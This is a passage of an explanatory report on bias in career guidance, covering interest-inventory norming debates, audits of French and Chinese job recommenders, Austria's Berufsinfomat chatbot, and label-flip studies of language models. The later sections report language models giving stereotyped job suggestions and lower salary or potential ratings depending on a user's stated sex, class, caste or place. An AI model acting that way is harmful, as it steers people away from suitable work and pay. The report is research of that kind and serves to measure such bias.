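Prediger and Cole's first answer was that the two counts can't be compared directly. Whoever writes an inventory chooses the activities, and could raise everybody's mechanical score by adding more appealing ones. So a raw score of six on one scale doesn't necessarily mean more interest than a five on another. This is a good argument against raw scores, but combined norms solve the problem just as well as same-sex norms do.

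To justify same-sex norms in particular, supporters needed to show that the same answer can mean different things from a man and from a woman. They compared this to measuring "interest in snow" in Minnesota and Mississippi, where differences in residents' scores would partly reflect the weather. Similarly, if a girl and a boy each like eight mechanical activities, but hardly anyone has ever encouraged the girl to touch an engine, her interest may be stronger than his.

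The two camps also made different guesses about whether she would enjoy the work. Nancy Cole and Gary Hanson had described both. One was that people will be satisfied only in occupations that fit how they were brought up, at least until upbringing changes. The other was that people will find satisfaction in a wider range of work once it opens to them, whatever their upbringing. Prediger and Cole admitted that there was little clear information about who would be satisfied in fields new to their sex. They preferred the second guess because they thought it less harmful to suggest a career that someone rejects than never to mention one that would have suited her.

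I think their reply to the census argument is stronger. They pointed out that if suggestions should match the workforce, an inventory in the 1850s would have recommended farming to nearly all men and homemaking to nearly all women. The number of women in a job depends on what employers want and whom they will hire, as well as on what women like. Prediger and Cole thought it would be foolish for a woman to consider engineering without considering the barriers she might meet there. But they wanted her to receive that information separately from her interest score, so that she could weigh it herself.

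### What the hit rates can settle

Both sides also appealed to accuracy. In ACT's studies, a "hit" meant that a person's highest score matched the type of their college major or job. Hanson and colleagues summarise three of these studies, one that tested 10,578 college seniors already in their majors and two that followed students up later. *The Validity of Diverse Procedures for Reporting Interest Scores* (Prediger, Noeth and Hanson, 1978), published in a volume from the National Institute of Education, analyses longitudinal data.

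| Students | Same-sex norms | Combined norms | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| College seniors, women | 51% | not given | 44% |
| College seniors, men | 55% | not given | 53% |
| 1,073 community college entrants after five years, women | 44% | lower than 44% | 36% |
| The same, men | 38% | as good as same-sex norms | 33% |
| 1,443 college-bound students after about two and a half years, women | 39% | 39% | 33% |
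| The same, men | 43% | 40% | 42% |

Same-sex norms never do worse than the alternatives in this table. ACT's researchers concluded that an inventory could give men and women similar suggestions without losing accuracy, and the figures support that fairly well. They give much weaker support to the idea that same-sex norms are more accurate than combined norms, because the biggest gains are over raw scores, and in the last study combined norms did exactly as well for women. When the researchers used a statistical method based on the whole profile instead of the highest score, the seniors' hit rates with raw and same-sex scores were also essentially the same.

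ACT and Holland both had interest inventories to sell. In 1975 Holland and Gary Gottfredson reported that raw scores predicted college women's career preferences better than same-sex norms did, with no difference for men. Dale Prediger, an ACT researcher, reanalysed the women's data by calculating how often the inventory suggested the right field within each occupational group. He found hit rates of about 40 per cent for both raw and same-sex scores.

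The two sides could disagree like this because they averaged hit rates differently. An inventory that recommended Social work to every college-educated woman would be right 70 per cent of the time, by the census figures above. But its hit rate would be 100 per cent for the Social type and zero for each of the other five, giving an unweighted average of 17 per cent across the six types. Su and colleagues note that overall hit rates tended to favour Holland's position, while unweighted averages tended to favour ACT's.

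In Gottfredson and Holland's two groups of college women, guessing the most common kind of preference for every woman was right 72 and 62 per cent of the time, more often than Holland's own Self-Directed Search. For guidance, the unweighted average seems the better measure, because an inventory's success with future teachers doesn't help a woman who would make a good engineer.

### Changing the questions

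Even ACT's researchers had some reservations about same-sex norms. Hanson and colleagues report that some people called it unfair to treat men and women differently, that counsellors found the statistics hard to explain, and that people who asked for scores on both sets of norms got conflicting reports. Same-sex norms also leave someone who identifies as neither a man nor a woman with no comparison group, a problem the researchers do not mention.

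They proposed instead to write questions that men and women answer alike. Combined norms, with one cut-off for everybody, would then give both sexes similar suggestions. Earlier attempts had shown that light editing was not enough. Gary Gottfredson asked 94 high school girls about job titles such as "policeman" and "police officer" and found essentially no difference in their answers. He and Holland also replaced 12 of the 22 Realistic items in the Self-Directed Search. Women's Realistic scores rose substantially, but their Social, Artistic and Conventional scores were so high that their highest-scoring types stayed the same.

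ACT tested more than 200 items on over 10,000 people, from ninth-graders to adults at community colleges. Its researchers generally kept an item if the shares of men and women who liked it were within 10 percentage points of each other, and if it correlated with the right scale of ACT's older inventory. The resulting Unisex ACT Interest Inventory (UNIACT) had 90 items, 15 for each of the six types. About 80 per cent of the items met the 10-point rule. The Social scale was the hardest to balance, and only seven of its 15 items met the rule.

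Men's and women's scores on the six scales had a median overlap of 92 per cent. The overlap was lowest on the Realistic scale, at 82 per cent, compared with 59 per cent on ACT's older inventory and 35 per cent on the Self-Directed Search in another sample. The gap of 1.14 that Morris found on the Strong's Realistic scale corresponds to an overlap of about 57 per cent.

Even with a median overlap of 92 per cent, boys and girls could get quite different advice. UNIACT placed people on a map of the world of work with 12 outer regions. In a test group of 1,851 eleventh-graders, 25 per cent of the boys but only 8 per cent of the girls landed in the two regions that Hanson and colleagues single out for work with things. This was partly because the map used a scale running from things to people, which combined the modest Realistic and Social gaps into a larger one, with an overlap of only 76 per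 cent. In a national sample the figures were much closer, at 17 and 13 per cent, but those students had not taken UNIACT, and ACT estimated their positions from an older inventory.

### Do balanced questions measure the same interest?

Holland's side feared that removing the sex difference from an inventory would make it less predictive. In *Criterion-Related Validity of Sex-Restrictive and Unisex Interest Scales*, Lamb and Prediger gave both UNIACT and the older ACT inventory to about 1,600 high school seniors and 2,000 college seniors. Scores based on balanced items, unbalanced items and same-sex norms matched the students' chosen occupations or majors about equally well.

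Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the scales measure the same thing, though. Su and colleagues point out that Realistic interests include both machines and the outdoors. On one Kuder inventory, the gap between men and women was 1.14 for mechanical interests and only 0.18 for outdoor ones. A test author who removes the items with the largest gaps will therefore mostly remove items about machines. A girl who loves engines and hates camping could then score lower on the "balanced" Realistic scale than on the old one, even though the reform was meant to help girls like her.

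Su and colleagues also cite a 2007 comparison in which the Self-Directed Search and a revised UNIACT assigned people to the same type only about half the time. Some of that disagreement is ordinary measurement error, since a person with two nearly equal scores can easily switch types. We also can't tell from the comparison which inventory was wrong.

ACT argued in its defence that many of the old items measured the wrong thing. Someone's answer to "repair a hot rod" may reflect ideas about who repairs hot rods as much as an interest in mechanics. If so, removing the item improves the scale. But the 10-point rule compares all men with all women, so an item fails whether the gap comes from such ideas or from a real difference in interest. A test for differential item functioning gives a better reason for removing an item, because it compares only men and women with similar interests overall.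 However, it has to estimate those interests from other items, which may be skewed as well.

### What inventories do now

The controversy faded without being resolved. Su and colleagues' figures for inventories in print in 2009 show how much the results still depended on the choice of test. The last two columns apply the earlier calculation to each inventory's gap between men and women on Realistic interests, assuming that the inventory suggests technical work to the top-scoring fifth of a group with equal numbers of men and women.

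| Inventory | Scoring | Gap (d) | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career Occupational Preference System, revised | Raw | 0.16 | 22% | 18% |
| UNIACT, revised | Combined norms | 0.40 | 26% | 14% |
| O\*NET Interest Profiler | Raw | 0.81 | 31% | 9% |
| Strong | Combined norms | 1.16 | 34% | 6% |
| Self-Directed Search | Raw | 1.70 | 38% | 2% |

The first row is based on only 400 people. An inventory can also be balanced on one scale but not on another. The revised UNIACT had a gap of 0.62 on Social interests, larger than the Strong's 0.40.

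The 1974 edition of the Strong reported general interests on combined norms but also used same-sex norms, and the Strong's occupational scales still compared women with women and men with men in 2004. In *Revised Strong Interest Inventory assessment* (2004), Morris, Thompson and colleagues scored 2,250 employed adults on both the male and the female scale for each of 122 occupations in that year's edition. The two scales correlated at 0.85 on average, so for most jobs the choice of scale made little difference. But the correlation was only 0.40 for retail sales representatives and 0.54 for administrative assistants.

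The Strong's occupational scales now pool the sexes, so two people with identical answers get identical results, which same-sex norms did not guarantee. But a woman in a mostly male occupation may find that the scale for her own job mainly describes the men in it.

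## What different suggestions have men and women been shown to receive?

Anyone with an inventory's scoring rules can work out how often it will suggest technical jobs to women. Job boards and chatbots rarely publish their rules, so researchers have to collect and compare the suggestions that men and women get. These may differ because women asked for something different, such as shorter hours or a workplace near home, or because the system changes its suggestions when a profile says "female." To separate these causes, a French team compared real men and women who had asked for similar jobs. Two economists instead submitted invented profiles, identical except for sex and name, to Chinese job boards.

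### A French recommender that did not know anyone's sex

In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) audited MUSE, a job recommender that researchers had built with the French public employment service. The service was not using MUSE when the paper came out, so the figures describe what jobseekers would have seen. MUSE was trained on hires in one region, Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, between 2019 and mid-2022. The records cover 1.2 million jobseekers, 2.2 million vacancies and about 286,000 hires.

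MUSE picks 1,000 vacancies for each person and ranks them by how likely the person is to be hired. It uses search criteria, qualifications, past jobs, CV text and details such as the number of children. The developers left out the person's sex, but a separate program predicted it correctly about 88 per cent of the time from items such as education, desired wage and desired occupation.

The researchers looked at the vacancy ranked first for each of the 358,682 people registered in one week of April 2022. On average, the vacancies suggested to women paid 2.3 per cent less than those suggested to men, were half a kilometre nearer home and involved almost three fewer hours a week. They were also 4 percentage points less likely to offer a permanent contract.

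How much of this would remain between men and women who wanted the same things? A man whose search looks like no woman's has no counterpart, so the researchers dropped everyone whose sex the program could guess with more than 95 per cent confidence. That left 234,145 people, for whom they estimated this equation:

Y = μ₀(Z) + τG + ε

Y is a feature of the suggested vacancy, such as its wage. Z is the person's qualifications and search criteria, including the desired occupation, wage, hours and location. G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. μ₀(Z) is the average Y for men with a given Z, τ is the average difference in Y between women and men with the same qualifications and search criteria, and ε is everything else that affects Y.

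The criteria combine in too many ways to compare matching men and women group by group, so the researchers used double machine learning. One model predicts the vacancy's wage from the criteria, and another predicts the person's sex from the same criteria. τ is negative if women whose criteria look typically male still get lower-paid suggestions than the first model predicts.

| Women's top suggestion compared with men's | All jobseekers | Comparable men and women | Comparable men and women, at equal criteria and qualifications |
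|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Distance from home | −0.47 km | −0.23 km | +0.40 km |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Executive post | −0.4 points | −0.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Occupation where under 20% of jobseekers are women | −41.1 points | −21.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Fit with the person's own criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

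Among comparable people, criteria and qualifications account for about three-quarters of the wage gap, 85 per cent of the gap in mostly male occupations and about 60 per cent of the contract gap. The unexplained part of the wage gap is 25 per cent, which is the 0.4 in the last column divided by 1.6, the gap among comparable people. Bied and colleagues report 17 per cent because they divide by the 2.3 in the first column, which covers a different group of people. Either way, the unexplained amount is small, at €8 on a monthly wage of €2,000.

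The last row is harder to explain by preferences, because few people want a job that matches their wishes less well. The researchers checked whether each vacancy met the person's criteria for distance, occupation, wage, contract and hours, and averaged the five results. A gap of 0.011 therefore means about one extra unmet criterion for every 18 women.

Bied and colleagues also compared the suggestions with what people did. The next table covers only jobseekers who found a job during the test weeks, and its last two columns cover only those whose applications the researchers could see. All the gaps are between men and women with equal criteria and qualifications.

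| Women compared with men | Jobs they got | MUSE's suggestions to the same people | Jobs they applied for | MUSE's suggestions to the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised wage | −1.0% | −0.5% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Permanent contract | −3.4 points | −2.7 points | −2.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Mostly male occupation | −14.1 points | −5.8 points | −14.2 points | −6.7 points |
| Weekly hours | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
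| Distance from home | −1.7 km | +0.5 km | −4.3 km | +0.5 km |
| Fit with own criteria | −0.019 | −0.022 | −0.029 | −0.025 |

MUSE did not exaggerate the differences it had learned from. It suggested mostly male occupations to women more often than women applied for them, and it suggested jobs with somewhat longer hours than the ones they applied for. The differences in wage and contract were about the same size as in the applications.

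A smaller gap between men and women is not always better. Women applied for jobs 4.3 kilometres nearer home than comparable men did, but MUSE suggested jobs slightly further from home to women than to men. This does not help a mother who has to reach the nursery by five. MUSE was still slightly more accurate for women by the usual measure. The job a person later got was among its top 20 suggestions for 36.6 per cent of women and 33.3 per cent of men.

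A gap that disappears when men and women enter the same criteria may still be harmful. A woman may ask for part-time work because she can't find childcare, or enter a low desired wage because she has never earned more. The audit takes those entries as given. It also uses applications as a rough guide to what people want, although job boards may already have been showing men and women different vacancies.

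### Identical men and women on Chinese job boards

That possibility partly motivated *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Kuhn, 2024). Between July 2020 and April 2021, Zhang and Kuhn ran 2,240 fictitious profiles on China's four largest job boards, which together carry more than 70 per cent of the country's online vacancies. The profiles in each pair had the same education, experience, current wage and desired job, and differed only in sex, a compulsory field on all four boards, and a name to suit it. Half the pairs were in their mid-twenties and half in their mid-thirties. On each board the profiles covered 35 kinds of job, some mostly female, some mostly male and some mixed.

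Zhang and Kuhn logged in to both profiles in a pair at the same time and recorded the first 20 vacancies shown to each. Two weeks later they collected the top ten, had both profiles apply for all ten, refreshed the page and collected ten more. They repeated this twice at two-week intervals, collecting 177,320 recommendations in all.

Of the vacancies shown to a profile, 12.4% were not shown to its twin. The rate was 7.3% before any applications and 17.6% in the last batch. It ranged from 8.1% to 15.7% across job boards.

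Sex does not explain all of this difference. Boards add new vacancies all the time, and some deliberately spread applicants across jobs, so even two identical men might see slightly different lists. The experiment included no such pairs, so it could not measure how much their lists would differ. Zhang and Kuhn reason that chance can explain at most 7.3 of every 100 vacancies, because that was the rate of difference at the start.

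However, vacancies shown only to the man advertised 1.54 per cent more pay than those shown only to the woman, or 3,118 yuan a year, and chance would not produce a systematic difference in pay. The man's vacancies also required 0.17 more years of experience and were nearly 3 percentage points more likely to come from a firm with at least 1,000 employees. Required education was the same. The pay gap was 3.3 per cent in mostly male kinds of job.

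These figures leave out the 87.6 per cent of vacancies that both twins saw. Over the whole list, the average advertised wage differed by only about 0.2 per cent (0.124 × 1.54). The gap that remained in the French audit was 0.4 per cent, so neither study found a large pay gap once men and women had asked for the same work.

The wording of the vacancies differed much more. Zhang and Kuhn found that, of the 172 most common words and short phrases, 36 appeared significantly more often in the women's vacancies and 22 in the men's.

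| | More common in vacancies that only the woman saw | More common in vacancies that only the man saw |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Listening, writing, cooperation, administrative tasks | Planning, decision-making, engineering, leadership |
| Benefits | Maternity leave, parental leave, medical insurance | Commission, company stock, free meals |
| Hours | Regular hours, flexible schedules, weekly breaks | Overtime, night work, long trips |
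| Personal qualities | Patient, careful, punctual; also face and figure | Entrepreneurial, able to work under pressure |

Zhang and Kuhn used earlier research, a survey of American workers, a survey of Chinese workers and ChatGPT to check whether such words match common stereotypes. A word's female score, from 0 to 4, is the number of these sources that linked it with women. Vacancies that only the woman saw scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on female wording than those that only the man saw. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random vacancy from the woman's group would score higher than one from the man's about two times in three. The vacancies that only the man saw scored just 0.13 standard deviations higher on male wording.

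The scores use only words that already differed between the two sides, so the reasoning could be circular. But the pattern held when Zhang and Kuhn used all 172 words.

### How the boards produced the difference

The first 20 vacancies are the most informative because they were shown before any profile had clicked on or applied for anything, and before any recruiter had had time to look at one. The vacancies shown to men and women already differed in firm size, required experience and wording, although the wage gap was not yet statistically significant. Since the twins differed only in sex and name, the boards must have used one or the other. Zhang and Kuhn think it was the declared sex, because an algorithm has little need to infer sex from a name when it is already on the form.

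A job board could have learned to associate women with patience and men with leadership without a programmer writing that rule. The pattern could have come from the applications of similar users, or from the vacancies that recruiters tend to fill with women.

Zhang and Kuhn tested whether later events widened the gap. Profiles that recruiters viewed more often saw lists that differed more from their twins' lists, so the boards apparently used recruiters' interest as a signal. But these extra differences did not push women towards vacancies with lower pay or more stereotyped wording. The gap in female wording grew from 0.45 to 0.58 standard deviations over the first two weeks, before anyone had applied for a job, and then stayed about the same.

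Applying for the recommended jobs had no detectable effect on the gap. This is limited evidence against the feedback loops described earlier, because the twins applied for whatever was at the top of their lists, and more than 85 per cent of their applications were for the same vacancies. Real men and women choose for themselves, and a job board could learn far more from their choices.

The experiment also could not detect whether boards steer women and men into different occupations, such as nursing and engineering, which is the kind of steering that matters most for career guidance. Every profile listed the same current and desired occupation, so the boards had little opportunity to do this. The wages on the profiles were also about twice the urban average, so the results may not apply to poorly paid workers. They may also not apply to boards in countries where using sex as an input is unlawful,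 and the boards studied may have changed their algorithms since 2021.

The fictitious woman had said nothing about hours. Some real women will prefer the vacancies with regular hours, but others might be happy to travel and work nights.

Sex can also affect who sees a vacancy for reasons that have nothing to do with suitability. Zhang and Kuhn describe an earlier field experiment in which Lambrecht and Tucker bought job advertisements on Facebook. Women were less likely than men to see them. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation was that shops pay more to reach women, so Facebook's system, which favoured cheap views, showed the job advertisements to men more often.

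### Austria's career chatbot

Both of these audits begin with people who have named an occupation, but people often ask chatbots what they should become before they have chosen one.

The Austrian public employment service (AMS) opened its chatbot, Berufsinfomat, to the public on 3 January 2024. The program searches the service's databases of occupations and courses, and then one of OpenAI's language models writes the answer. Users soon found that the answers depended on sex. Prietl (2024), in *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?* ("Does artificial intelligence have a gender?"), repeats an example from the Austrian technology site Futurezone about an invented 25-year-old with a Matura, the school certificate that qualifies Austrians for university. The suggestions for a woman included work in health care or the creative trades, while a man of the same age with the same certificate got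 technical and commercial jobs.

The complaints reached parliament within days. On 11 January, Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits (2024) put 16 questions to the labour minister in *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*. They added that Berufsinfomat had suggested creative occupations to a gay man who had said nothing about his interests, and had advised that employers of people with HIV should be ready to make adjustments, possibly including assistive technology. They also cited a newspaper report that the city of Basel used the same off-the-shelf software to direct tourists to sights and restaurants.

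Examples like these show that the chatbot could give stereotyped advice, but not how often it did. A language model may answer the same question differently the next time, and people tend to share the most striking answers. To measure how often the advice is stereotyped, someone would have to ask each question many times for each sex.

The labour minister, Kocher (2024), replied on 11 March that the service's own department for women had tested the chatbot in December 2023 and reported problems with how it treated men and women. The operating company worked on these problems but had not solved them all by the launch. AMS therefore knew about the weakness before it released the chatbot.

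Lindner and colleagues had also asked how the service had made sure that the training data contained no bias. Kocher replied that there were no training data, because nobody had trained a model for Berufsinfomat. The service had indeed not trained a model, but OpenAI had trained the one the chatbot uses on a great deal of text. Kocher's list of changes before the launch includes letting the chatbot draw more on that model's general knowledge, so that it could answer questions outside the service's databases. This probably made it easier for stereotypes to get into its answers.

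The service made a first round of corrections on 5 January and added measures against gender bias on 10 January. On 19 January it improved answers to people who mention children, religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Kocher describes how the gender correction works:

1. The developers searched about 140,000 questions from users for words connected with sex and found about 5,000 in which a biased answer was possible. They chose about 1,000 of these for testing.
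2. They built an AI-based indicator that judges whether a new question needs special treatment.
3. If it does, the program rewrites the question in neutral form before searching the databases. "Which jobs suit a 25-year-old woman with a Matura?" might become "Which jobs suit a 25-year-old with a Matura?"
4. Extra instructions tell the language model to avoid stereotypes when it writes the answer.
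5. The developers then checked 100 to 200 random questions from the gender set, and as many from all questions, to make sure that the correction worked where it should and stayed off elsewhere.

Rewriting the question is sensible when users state their sex directly, but German speakers often reveal it through a job title, such as *Koch* for a male cook or *Köchin* for a female one. Kocher doesn't list the words the developers searched for, so it's unclear whether they caught such cases. He also doesn't report how many of the test questions still produced different advice for men and women.

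*Berufsinfomat* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the tool as active and records only one major update so far, a redesign with improvements against gender bias. In *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat …*, an interview from June 2026, Thomas Mader, who heads the AMS section for career information and research, acknowledges that the system had linked occupations with stereotypes, and not only about sex. He blames the language model's general knowledge, which the AMS could not shut out completely. Staff now meet every month to review the content and users' negative feedback.

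That routine will catch answers that look wrong to the recipient. It is less likely to catch any bias in a woman's reasonable list of health-care jobs, because she never sees the list a man would have got. Neither Mader nor the OECD entry gives figures on whether men and women with the same background now receive the same suggestions.

AMS reports giving 122,150 answers through its chatbot, Berufsinfomat, in 2025. That is fewer than the roughly 140,000 questions the chatbot had received by 20 January 2024, when many visitors were presumably trying to expose its mistakes. People completed AMS's older interest questionnaire, the Berufskompass, about 140,750 times in 2025. Since one person can ask the chatbot several questions, more people probably still get advice from the questionnaire.

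### Changing only the sex in a prompt

Researchers had found similar behaviour in language models before Berufsinfomat opened. In 2023 Abel Salinas and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to recommend jobs for people of different genders and nationalities. Both models tended to recommend secretarial work to women and consistently suggested low-paid jobs for Mexican workers. Only the stated gender or nationality changed between requests (a label-flip test), so the models could not have been responding to different interests. The versions they tested are long out of date.

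Results for newer models are less clear-cut. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models that anyone can download, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1. They wrote 40 job advertisements with the help of another model. Half used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and titles such as Regional Director, while the other half used "communal" words such as "supportive" and titles such as Patient Care Coordinator.

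Each model played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications and differed only in sex. In a separate task, the model played a male or female jobseeker and rated the jobseeker's interest in the job.

| Average score | Agentic advertisements | Communal advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, female candidate | 6.72 | 7.53 | +0.82 |
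| Recruiter, male candidate | 6.85 | 7.11 | +0.26 |
| Female jobseeker | 8.35 | 8.47 | +0.12 |
| Male jobseeker | 8.46 | 8.22 | −0.23 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the recruiter results as a penalty for women in agentic (competitive) jobs, because women scored clearly lower for these than for communal (supportive) jobs, while the difference for men was not statistically significant. However, women scored only 0.13 points below men for agentic jobs and 0.42 points above them for communal ones. Averaged over all the advertisements, the models recommended women slightly more strongly than men. They seem to have favoured women for communal jobs more than they penalised them for agentic ones.

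This could still steer people. If a job board ranked vacancies by these scores, communal jobs would rise further up a woman's list than a man's. However, the evidence for a difference between the sexes is weaker than the headline result. Finding a clear effect for women and an unclear one for men does not prove that the two effects differ, and the difference between them is about 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

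The wording of the advertisement mattered more than the job title. When the models were given only the description, communal language still raised women's scores by 0.69 points and men's by 0.28, and again only the women's increase was significant. When they were given only the title, neither sex's scores changed significantly. This resembles the result from the Chinese boards, where the twins wanted the same kind of job and the sharpest differences were in the text.

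In the jobseeker task, where the same models spoke as the person instead of judging somebody else, the stereotype almost disappeared. Female jobseekers rated the two kinds of advertisement about equally. Male jobseekers slightly preferred agentic ones, but this preference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for some models giving higher scores overall. In another test, which also varied race, men's and women's average scores differed by at most 0.16 points within any racial group.

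All six models are far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what most users get. The results also come from asking the models to score job advertisements that the researchers supplied. Suggesting careers to a school-leaver is a different task because the model also selects which occupations to mention.

Some recent tests on the employer's side have found the reverse of the old pattern. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit by An and colleagues, who used more than 360,000 randomised CVs and found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. Averaging the results by sex alone would partly hide both effects.

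Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reported in October that, in a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, the same candidate received very different salary advice depending on gender. A chatbot could therefore suggest the same occupation to a woman and a man but advise the woman to ask for a lower salary.

With this many responses, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. If half of the responses concerned each sex and all were independent, a gap of little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation would be enough. For someone preparing to ask for a raise, the useful figure is the gap in dollars for the same job, experience and city.

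## What is known about bias by class and age?

Most tests of career guidance systems compare men with women, as the French and Chinese audits did. Sex is easier to test than class or age, because many systems record it and a researcher can change it in an invented profile with one word. Research on class is newer and mostly concerns language models. Research on age often covers systems that do something other than suggest occupations.

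### Six language models as school counsellors

The most detailed figures on class are in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, by Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026). They told six language models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience, then described an American student and asked for a judgement.

The researchers wrote 900 short descriptions of students. These covered ten situations, such as applying to college or missing too many lessons, at nine levels of detail, with ten versions of each combination. Each description appeared with 15 labels. One label, "a student", served as the comparison. Four described class (low-income, working-class, middle-class and affluent), eight combined race with sex, and two described an immigrant background. With three questions per labelled description, each model gave 40,500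 answers, and the six models together gave 243,000.

The models had to answer each question with a single letter, which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 4. Graduation planning, for example, had three questions. One was about the student's future, with answers ranging from service work (1) to a professional career (4). The other two were about the student's potential and chance of success. The researchers averaged the three scores.

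At the lowest level of detail, the label was the only information the models had about the student. The table shows how much their average ratings for labelled students differed from those for the unlabelled student.

| Situation | Low-income student | Affluent student | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | −0.59 | +0.39 | 0.98 |
| College counselling | −0.42 | +0.47 | 0.89 |

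Working-class students got about the same ratings as low-income students. The scale spans only three points, so a difference of 0.98 covers about a third of it.

Some of this gap could be accurate prediction. Children of rich parents go to college more often, so it is reasonable to predict a higher chance of success for the richer student when family income is the only information available. That doesn't make it good advice, just as it isn't good advice to leave "mechanic" off a mechanically minded girl's list. Nor is it a good reason to rate the poorer student's potential lower. The averages combine questions about prediction, advice and potential, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

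The multiple-choice format probably enlarged the gap too, because the models had to choose one answer. A human counsellor who knew only that a student was poor would ask about grades, and a chatbot in an ordinary conversation can also ask questions or suggest several options.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested 756 combinations of label, situation and level of detail, using the six situations in which answers to the three questions were reasonably consistent. After correction for the number of tests, 111 combinations (14.7 per cent) differed significantly from the unlabelled student. The correction is designed to limit false positives to about one in 20 significant results, so five or six of the 111 may be due to chance. The other 645 may still include small differences that the tests missed, because each test used only 180 answers per label.

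Many of the differences favoured groups that teachers tend to underestimate. When given only a label, the models rated Black girls 0.37 points above the unlabelled student in college counselling, and Asian girls 0.36 above. But for gifted programmes, they rated Hispanic boys 0.28 points below the unlabelled student, and immigrant students 0.34 below.

The oddest results came from vignettes that described a student in vaguely negative terms, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged". Nearly every label raised the ratings in these vignettes, for example by 0.62 points for Asian girls in graduation planning and by 0.56 for Black boys in gifted programmes. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that the models were compensating for the negative description. Alternatively, any personal detail may make a student seem more sympathetic than "a student" does. The experiment didn't include a label with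 no social meaning, such as "left-handed", which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

### What grades and attendance change

When the vignette gave only a class label, the models' ratings for the four class groups differed from the comparison by 0.31 points on average, ignoring direction. The difference fell to 0.08 when the vignette also gave average grades and attendance, such as a grade point average of 2.8 and 88 per cent attendance. For race, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Some of the remaining difference is presumably chance, because random differences don't cancel out when their direction is ignored.

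A guidance chatbot should therefore ask about grades and interests before it suggests anything. Facts about the student did not remove every difference, though. One question was whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. With a vaguely positive description, the models' answers leaned more towards lack of effort for working-class students than for the unlabelled student, by 0.23 points. With average grades and attendance, they leaned less towards it, by 0.29 points. The second result may not be a fault, as a good counsellor might also suspect that a working-class student with middling grades has faced obstacles.

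The models also differed widely. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest class gap. GPT-5.2 had very small gaps, and only the working-class label made a statistically significant difference to its average ratings. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points above the unlabelled student when it was given their grades and attendance.

An average across all levels of detail can hide most of this bias. By that measure, DeepSeek Chat, the most typical of the six models, rated low-income students only 0.03 points below the comparison. A school that saw only that figure might conclude that the model had no class bias worth worrying about. But the six models' ratings differed most by class when the prompt gave little detail, as when a student types one vague sentence.

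### Advice about pay in India

Caste and the difference between city and village are important parts of social position in India. In *RupeeBias* (2026), Nair, Talaviya and colleagues tested whether these affect the advice that language models give about pay. They put 39,150 questions to each of nine models, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The imaginary users were software engineers, computer science graduates and freelance developers who asked what starting salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge a client.

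Each question mentioned one characteristic out of 87, including 24 castes and related categories and five kinds of place, from a big city to a village. Other questions mentioned religion, region, gender or disability. Everything else in the question stayed the same. For any two answers, a and b, the researchers calculated:

gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100

The average gap across the nine models was 20.2 per cent, roughly the difference between telling one person to expect 1,000,000 rupees and an otherwise identical person to expect 1,225,000.

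However, the formula ignores which of the two people got the higher figure, so it measures inconsistency as well as bias. Suppose a model picks at random between 1,000,000 and 1,200,000 rupees, whoever asks. Half the pairs will match and the other half will differ by 18 per cent, giving an average gap of 9 per cent without any bias. Nair and colleagues used the models' least random setting, but a trivial change in wording can still change the answer.

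They therefore also checked whether the same groups kept coming out ahead. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's W, is 1 if every version of a question ranks the groups in the same order. Random rankings would score well under 0.1 here. These are the results in English for five of the models:

| Model | Average gap, all characteristics | Agreement on order of castes | Agreement on order of places |
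|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 0.196 | 0.412 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 0.269 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 0.149 | 0.353 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 0.101 | 0.152 |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 0.089 | 0.247 |

The two models with the largest gaps had the least stable rankings, and Sarvam's order of castes was not significantly different from chance. Much of their 27 and 40 per cent gaps is probably due to inconsistency, which makes their salary advice unreliable but is not the same as caste bias. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps and a steadier order, which looks more like bias in the usual sense, although agreement on castes was still far from complete.

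All nine models ranked places more consistently than castes. For freelance work, they often suggested charging a customer from a village less than one from a big city, which villagers might welcome. Asking the models to be fair and unbiased reduced the gaps in most models' salary estimates but increased those in GLM 5.1's.

The audit is about what to ask for in a job, and every user already works in technology or has a technology degree. It therefore can't show whether a model would suggest software engineering to a Dalit school-leaver from a village. It also doesn't vary family income or parents' occupation.

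### Whose jobs fit their interests?

A system that learns from people's careers can also disadvantage those with little education. Hanna, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Can everyone get interesting jobs?*, compared the interests of more than 250,000 American employees with the interest profiles of their jobs. The average correlation was 0.20, so jobs matched interests only loosely. Men had a slightly better fit than women. The largest differences were by education, with more educated people having jobs that suited their interests better, especially among women.

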